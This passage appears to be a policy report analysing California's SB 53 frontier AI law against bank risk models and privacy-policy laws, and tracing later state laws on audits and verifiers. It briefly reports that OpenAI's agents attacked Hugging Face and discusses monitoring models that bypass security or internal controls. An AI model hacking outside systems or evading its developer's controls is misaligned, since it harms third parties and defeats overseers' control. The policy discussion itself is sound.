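The repair came in December 2017, when regulators agreed an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but the total risk it reports cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules would give. Suppose the standard rules value a bank's risk at €100 billion and its models value it at €50 billion. With a basic capital requirement of 8 per cent, the results are as follows:

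| Method | Risk that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | €100 billion | €8 billion |
| The bank's models, without a floor | €50 billion | €4 billion |
| The bank's models, with the floor | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

Banks can still use models that understate risk, but the floor limits the reduction in their capital requirement to 27.5 per cent of the standard amount. It also reduces the reward for banks that choose loans that really are very safe. The European Union began applying the floor in 2025, at 50 per cent, and will not reach the full 72.5 per cent until 2030, twenty-six years after regulators agreed Basel II.

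Developers' judgements about capability thresholds resemble the banks' estimates, because in both cases a company measures its own risk and saves money if the result is lower. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, for example, spared it from adding safeguards. That does not show that OpenAI understated the model's autonomy, but a regulator would find this judgement much harder to check than a default rate. SB 53 also lacks the approval stage that Basel II had, and even that stage did not stop banks from understating their risk.

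A similar floor for AI would need an equivalent of the standard rules. For example, regulators could set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks on a standard test of weapons-related requests, regardless of what the developer concluded under its own framework. They would have to update the test often, and developers might train their filters to pass it. Banking supervisors, by contrast, could draw on decades of data on defaults when they chose their standard weights.

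### Websites that had to follow their own privacy policies

The law most like SB 53 is another California law, the Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties it shares them with, and explain how the company will announce changes to the policy. A company breaks the law if it violates its own policy deliberately, or if it does so carelessly and the violation is material. The act does not limit what a site may collect or share, so a policy can reserve the right to share everything and still comply.

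Many websites published privacy policies before the law required them, as AI developers did with safety frameworks, but the practice of publishing spread much faster than the protection did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, found in 1998 that only 14 per cent of the commercial sites it sampled told visitors anything about how they used personal data. By 2000 the figure was 88 per cent, after two years of public pressure and threats of regulation. Yet only about a fifth of the sites in the 2000 survey that collected personal data offered even partial versions of the four protections that the FTC recommended: notice, choice, access and security.

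The law's clearest success was with companies that had published nothing. Many early phone apps had no privacy policy, and in February 2012 California's Attorney General persuaded Apple, Google and four other companies to let users see an app's policy before downloading the app. Later that year the state sued Delta Air Lines because its app had no policy, but the state lost because federal airline law overrode its claim.

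The content of the policies did not improve in the same way. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Online Privacy Notice Readability* (Milne, Culnan and Greene, 2006) compared the notices of 312 websites in 2001 and 2003 and found that they had become longer and harder to read. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) collected more than a million policies from over 130,000 sites. It found that over twenty years the typical policy doubled in length and readers needed another year of schooling to follow it. Policies also consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies and the outside companies that ran them.

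California's law did not cause all of this. The first study ended before the law took effect in July 2004, and Europe's stricter data protection regulation later added a great deal of text. A long policy is also not necessarily vague. But two decades of compulsory publication did not make the policies clear or complete, and sites kept tracking people without disclosing it in them.

The FTC did most of the enforcement, using a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that long predates websites. At first it mainly pursued broken promises. In 2014 it settled with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages disappeared, although recipients could easily save them. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can impose an order and fine the company for breaking it. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 and Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking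 earlier orders.

A regulator that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise little, and SB 53 creates the same incentive. The FTC partly avoided this problem by enforcing its ban on unfair practices as well as its ban on deceptive ones. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argue that the FTC's settlements gradually became minimum standards that applied regardless of a company's own policy. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, that the FTC could treat poor data security as unfair in itself. California's suit against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law could lead to similar standards for AI, since a court can find a practice unfair even if the developer's framework allowed it.

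California's 2003 law did not prevent stricter rules, but the state took fifteen years to pass them. In 2018, under the threat of a ballot measure that a property developer had paid for, legislators gave consumers the right to see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. In 2020 voters approved a new agency to enforce these rights.

Hardly anyone reads the privacy policies of all the sites they visit, but a few organisations read every major AI safety framework and published several comparisons within a year. This makes public criticism a stronger force in AI. However, specialists can check many privacy promises by watching what data a site sends out, which is how researchers could show that policies left out the trackers. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check AI developers' promises about internal tests and the security of model weights.

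### Where firms' own plans raised standards

The table compares the three cases with frontier AI.

| | Pollution plans | Banks' risk models | Privacy policies | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders measure the harm? | Yes, from firms' own reports | Yes, from defaults | Partly, by tracing data | Hardly at all, though they can test filters |
| How often does it occur? | Daily | Regularly, with surges in a crisis | Constantly, in small amounts | Perhaps never, but at great cost |
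| How expert is the regulator? | Moderately | Very | Moderately | Growing in Europe, thin in the American states |
| How many firms are there? | Thousands | Mostly larger banks | Most commercial websites | A handful |
| Does the firm gain from doing what the public wants? | Often, through lower costs | No, since caution requires more capital | Rarely | Rarely |
| What happened? | Releases fell 30 per cent further, for some years | Banks understated their risk | More firms published, but clarity declined | – |

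Plans on their own raised standards in only one of the three industries, where firms could save money by carrying them out. Where serving the public's interest cost firms money, they published documents or built models but did not behave much more carefully. Those industries improved because of standards that the firms had not written, such as the banks' output floor or the FTC's ban on unfair practices. Salmonella limits may have done the same for meat.

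The bank and privacy cases also suggest that regulators can be slow to act even when the gap between a company's documents and its conduct is visible. Bank supervisors could have compared predicted and actual defaults from the start, and anyone with the right software could see trackers that a privacy policy did not mention, but regulators in both industries took many years to respond. For biological misuse, the gap may stay hidden until a disaster reveals it, so a regulator that waits for evidence of failure would take a much larger risk than banking supervisors did.

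The small number of frontier developers makes it more practical for AI laws to have regulators approve safety plans in advance. According to Coglianese and Lazer, early involvement by officials helps when nobody can say beforehand exactly what makes a plan acceptable, or when firms have reason to treat planning as a paper exercise. Advance approval is usually ruled out because there are too many sites. America's food regulator did not have the staff to approve fish processors' plans in advance, while Canada's better-funded regulator did approve them.

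By those tests, frontier AI is a strong candidate for prior approval. The criteria are unclear, the firms have a motive to do little, and an office with a dozen good specialists could read every framework the American laws require. None of the three state laws requires prior approval. Massachusetts has a cheaper version for pollution, in which a state-authorised planner must certify that each plan meets the state's criteria. The auditors in Illinois will instead check whether a developer complied with its own plan, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors the firm chooses and pays are likely to be somewhat lenient.

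Approval would help only if officials could tell a good framework from a bad one. The meat inspectors were in every plant every day and still could not judge the plans. In 2002, officials in two of the department's largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years, at their current pace, to review the plans they already had. Frontier developers revise their frameworks about once a year, sometimes more often. A regulator that far behind would be approving frameworks that the companies had already replaced.

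## Have the laws led to stricter rules or stood in their way?

Banking regulators and California's privacy legislators took more than a decade to add firm limits to rules that relied on companies' own documents. American legislators have returned to AI much sooner. Within a year of Newsom signing SB 53, New York had enacted a stricter law and then replaced it, Illinois had added audits to California's text, and California had passed two laws about auditors. These events are the first test of claim (c), that legislators will treat what firms already do as enough.

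### The case that the laws stand in the way

New York provides the best evidence. The act that Hochul signed in December 2025 banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the version that replaced it three months later took most of its text from California's SB 53. Hochul had objected that the original was not specific enough. SB 53 was a ready alternative because it was already law, and borrowing from it met her objection and spared companies a second set of rules.

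But SB 53 may also have saved New York's law. Hochul could have vetoed the act, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, leaving New York with no frontier AI law. A cautious governor had several reasons to want a milder text. CSIS reports that a requirement for outside audits in the bill's first version met fierce opposition, and in December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

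Other states have settled near the same level. Massachusetts is considering a bill, S. 2630, that uses California's revenue test and requires developers only to disclose whether they use outside auditors. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would go further by requiring audits and covering models that cost as little as $5 million in computing power if their developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS says the bill is not close to approval and may lose both features. CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as the "minimum common denominator" that the interested parties could accept.

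CSIS attributes this similarity partly to the same few companies, academics and campaign groups advising on both the state bills and the EU Code. Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. A company that has defeated an idea in one state will also be well prepared to defeat it in others.

That doesn't show that SB 53 blocked anything. If the law had become an excuse for doing no more, opponents of later bills would probably cite it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis from July, quotes objections to a proposal for state standards on AI auditing. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could have enough expertise. TechNet, a trade association, complained of conflicting state definitions and overlap with two other bills.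 Neither quoted objection was that SB 53 already does enough.

The committee also lists four California bills whose earlier versions required audits that were later removed. One was SB 53, and the other three dealt with health care or companion chatbots, which SB 53 barely touches. Industry opposition to audits explains these removals better than anything in SB 53 does. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise blames technology companies' lobbying for the weakening of SB 53.

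### Do the leading developers gain by raising rivals' costs?

Companies that shape a law can also use it against competitors. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in a 1983 paper. If a safety rule adds $1 to a leading firm's cost per subscription and $3 to its rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $2 as a result, the leader earns $1 more on each subscription. Oliver Williamson had described something similar in American coal mining in 1968, where a uniform wage increase hurt small mines, which depended on labour, more than large ones that used machines.

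AI developers' compliance costs could work the same way because many of them are fixed. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take up 0.025 per cent of revenue at a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and 5 per cent at one with $100 million.

SB 53, however, exempts the second developer from its main duties. Fortune (2025) names OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that must comply. CSIS counts only OpenAI and xAI, because the research group Epoch AI tracked just three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. That count is probably too low, since developers rarely publish their computing totals and Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53. On either count, the main duties don't apply to start-ups. A leading developer that wanted to burden start-ups would have wanted a low revenue threshold, but legislators raised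 it from $100 million to $500 million.

The theory is more plausible among the large firms. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, while a rival without a safety team would have to build one. But a rival can comply with a vague framework that costs almost nothing, so SB 53 is a poor way to burden competitors. Developers the law doesn't cover, including those that give their models away, also make it hard for anyone to raise prices.

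The lobbying record also fits the theory badly. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI lobbied against it. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, later became one of its early targets. Meta set up its own political group in California. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and had reason to fear costs for them, but under the theory, large firms such as OpenAI and Meta should welcome regulation.

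Anthropic asked for stricter rules in 2026 than it had in 2025. The model law it proposed in 2025 would have applied only to the largest developers and mainly required them to disclose their safety practices. CSIS was surprised that it contained no security measures. Such a law would have placed very little burden on Anthropic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in June 2026 that it was time "to go beyond transparency". He wanted qualified outsiders to test models above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

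Anthropic published a matching proposal under which outside evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. These rules would cost Anthropic nothing unless a legislature adopted them, but they could then be expensive, since the developers with the most capable models would be the most likely to have a release blocked.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

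OpenAI changed its position more sharply. In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, it argued against imposing compliance costs on small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when Newsom signed SB 53 the next month, an OpenAI spokesperson called it a path towards harmonisation with the federal government, "if implemented correctly". In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

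According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also proposed requiring stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

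OpenAI made this request about a month after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had already begun paying for such measures in response, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A legal duty would make its large competitors pay for them too. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expanded requirements could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones, though he allowed that the protections might also be necessary. The requirements would protect established companies in this way only if they reached smaller developers, and the proposal, as reported, does not lower the revenue threshold.

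A selfish motive would not make the rule a bad one. If OpenAI's competitors had to monitor their agents as carefully as OpenAI says it now does, the least careful of them would have to improve, which would raise the minimum standard. The amendments would also add a safety measure written by the state to SB 53, under which developers currently write their own.

But they are narrow. They address the accident OpenAI had just suffered and would not strengthen a weak filter on weapons-related requests. Read literally, the monitoring wording covers only conduct that could both bypass someone's security and compromise confidential information, so an agent that sabotaged a system without exposing data might not be covered.

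In Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack, although its reporting exception for models that deceive their developers might apply. Wiener and a former opponent of the law therefore agree that it needs to cover more, contrary to what claim (c) predicts.

### The case that the laws open the way

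A mild law can help a stricter one pass, as in Illinois. Legislators there copied the framework provision from California's SB 53 and could focus the debate on what they added, chiefly a yearly audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although it requires more of them than SB 53 does.

California has moved more slowly on audits. In a letter opposing an auditing bill, the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", with no agreed standards, no system of professional discipline and too few resources. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was this missing framework rather than a lack of interest. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws that begin to create the framework.

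One is CalMatters' *AB 1405*, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. The auditor must do the following:

- refuse work that involves checking its own designs, or any client in which it has an interest that could impair its independence
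- keep staff who held relevant jobs at the client off the audit for 12 months
- state in its report whether the client followed its internal safety protocols, where these are within the audit's scope, and what the auditor could not check
- keep the records for ten years

AB 1405 covers jobs and self-review more thoroughly than the Illinois law does. The agency running the registry can also add professional standards and remove auditors who break the rules. But neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires developers to hire an auditor. AB 1405 probably won't govern the Illinois audits, because registered auditors must list the California laws under which they work.

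The other law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy), goes beyond checking compliance. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks a model poses. The Illinois auditors don't have to assess those risks. An independent verification organisation could tell a developer that its threshold for biological weapons is too high.

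The act states that it does not require anyone to engage a verifier. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Its main incentive for developers applies in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A careful developer might pay for an audit to help defend itself against a negligence claim.

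The July version of the bill was stronger. It would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for systems that go well beyond it. The higher standard would have covered whether safeguards against misuse were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate. Both standards would also have been voluntary, but they would have given California an official description of a good safeguard, which a later law could have made compulsory. The final text drops the commission and both standards. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the two bills, neither of which requires anything of them as developers.

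The laws could also lead to stricter rules by producing evidence, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November with Scott Singer as lead writer. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that the next rules rest on better information. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American regulation, and that California needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports.

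So far the most influential evidence has come from Hugging Face, which disclosed the July attack, and from the reports that OpenAI and independent investigators then published. California's own incident summaries do not begin until 2027. The published frameworks have been more useful than these summaries, because critics can compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed a framework must be as one of the choices California still faces. SB 53 gives no agency the power to decide this by rule, so the courts or the Legislature will have to decide.

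New York's financial regulator could also make the RAISE Act's disclosure duties stricter without a new vote. California's Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, but they need the Legislature's approval. The recommendations must draw on technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

### Who writes "industry-consensus best practices"?

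SB 53 requires every large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". AB 1405 likewise directs auditors to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. These provisions could slowly raise the minimum, or they could require only what developers already do.

If five developers' filters let through 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent of jailbreak attempts on the same test, the resulting standard would depend on how its writers define good practice.

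| How the writers set the standard | Most jailbreaks allowed | Who has to improve |
|---|---|---|
| A level that all five already meet | 60% | Nobody |
| The result of the middle developer | 10% | The two weakest |
| The result of the best developer | 2% | Everyone else |

If all five developers must agree, the standard will probably be the one in the top row. Copying the middle developer helps at first, but once the two weakest have caught up, the middle result is still 10 per cent, so the standard stops rising until that developer improves. A standard based on the best result tightens whenever anyone makes a better filter. The EU Code's "state of the art" is closer to the bottom row, while "consensus" suggests something nearer the top.

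The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to write an industry-consensus standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members know more than anyone about how filters fail, and companies with weaker safeguards could learn a lot from its publications. But the standard would also bind the Forum's own members, and a member could satisfy SB 53 by citing a document it helped write.

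The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, can write guidelines without the companies' agreement. It published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models in 2024 and revised them in 2025. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, CSIS reports, so it can compare their safeguards. But NIST's guidelines are voluntary, and the agency answers to an administration that wants light regulation.

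The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. Companies that meet these standards can be presumed to comply with the Act, so they would have a strong reason to follow them. But the two bodies have concentrated on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and have fallen behind schedule, so frontier developers will probably rely on the Code for some time.

SB 813 could lead to stricter rules in another way. It requires the state to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and to report their findings to the Legislature. A developer with an excellent filter has a reason to argue for a standard that its competitors fail, because this would raise their costs, and the public could benefit. But the companies also share an interest in avoiding expense, which gives them a reason to oppose stricter standards.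 Much may depend on whether the agency records who wanted the stricter option, since legislators could then adopt it over the others' objections.

The verifiers may end up writing the standards. Applicants for designation propose their own benchmarks and methods, and developers choose and pay the verifier. A lenient verifier could therefore attract more clients, much as credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis. The agency must set up procedures for suspending verifiers that fail to follow appropriate standards, but these will deter leniency only if the agency has a clear idea of what those standards are.

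### Which steps tightened the rules?

The table lists the main steps since SB 53 and what each did to developers' duties.

| Step | Effect on developers |
|---|---|
| New York signs the original RAISE Act (December 2025) | Adds a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models |
| New York replaces it (March 2026) | Removes the ban; spreads California's duties, with more detail and a regulator that can make rules |
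| Illinois passes SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Spreads California's duties and adds a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| California passes SB 813 (September 2026) | No new duty; the state will designate expert verifiers |
| California passes AB 1405 (September 2026) | No new duty; auditors must register from 2029 |

The Illinois audit is the only substantive new duty on developers that has lasted, and it tests whether they kept their own promises. New York added a stricter duty but later removed it. The remaining changes spread California's requirements or prepare for audits that California does not yet require. No state has added a minimum standard for misuse safeguards.

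SB 53 is partly responsible for Illinois's rules, since legislators there copied its text, but less so for California's auditor laws. McNerney's office traces SB 813 to recommendations by the governor's expert panel, which also led to SB 53, so the two laws may have the same origin. The summer's incidents gave Newsom another reason to sign the auditor laws.

California could now add compulsory audits with a short amendment, because auditors will have a registry and rules to follow. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under the next governor, who takes office in January 2027 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California's new laws next year. They could copy the registry without requiring developers to use it, which would again spread a framework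 that has little effect on developers.

Wiener also said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Congress could make the same text a ceiling by adopting it and barring states from going further. But at least one federal proposal would require more. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. Unlike the Illinois auditors, the verifier would have to assess whether the developer's framework and its mitigation of detected risks were adequate.
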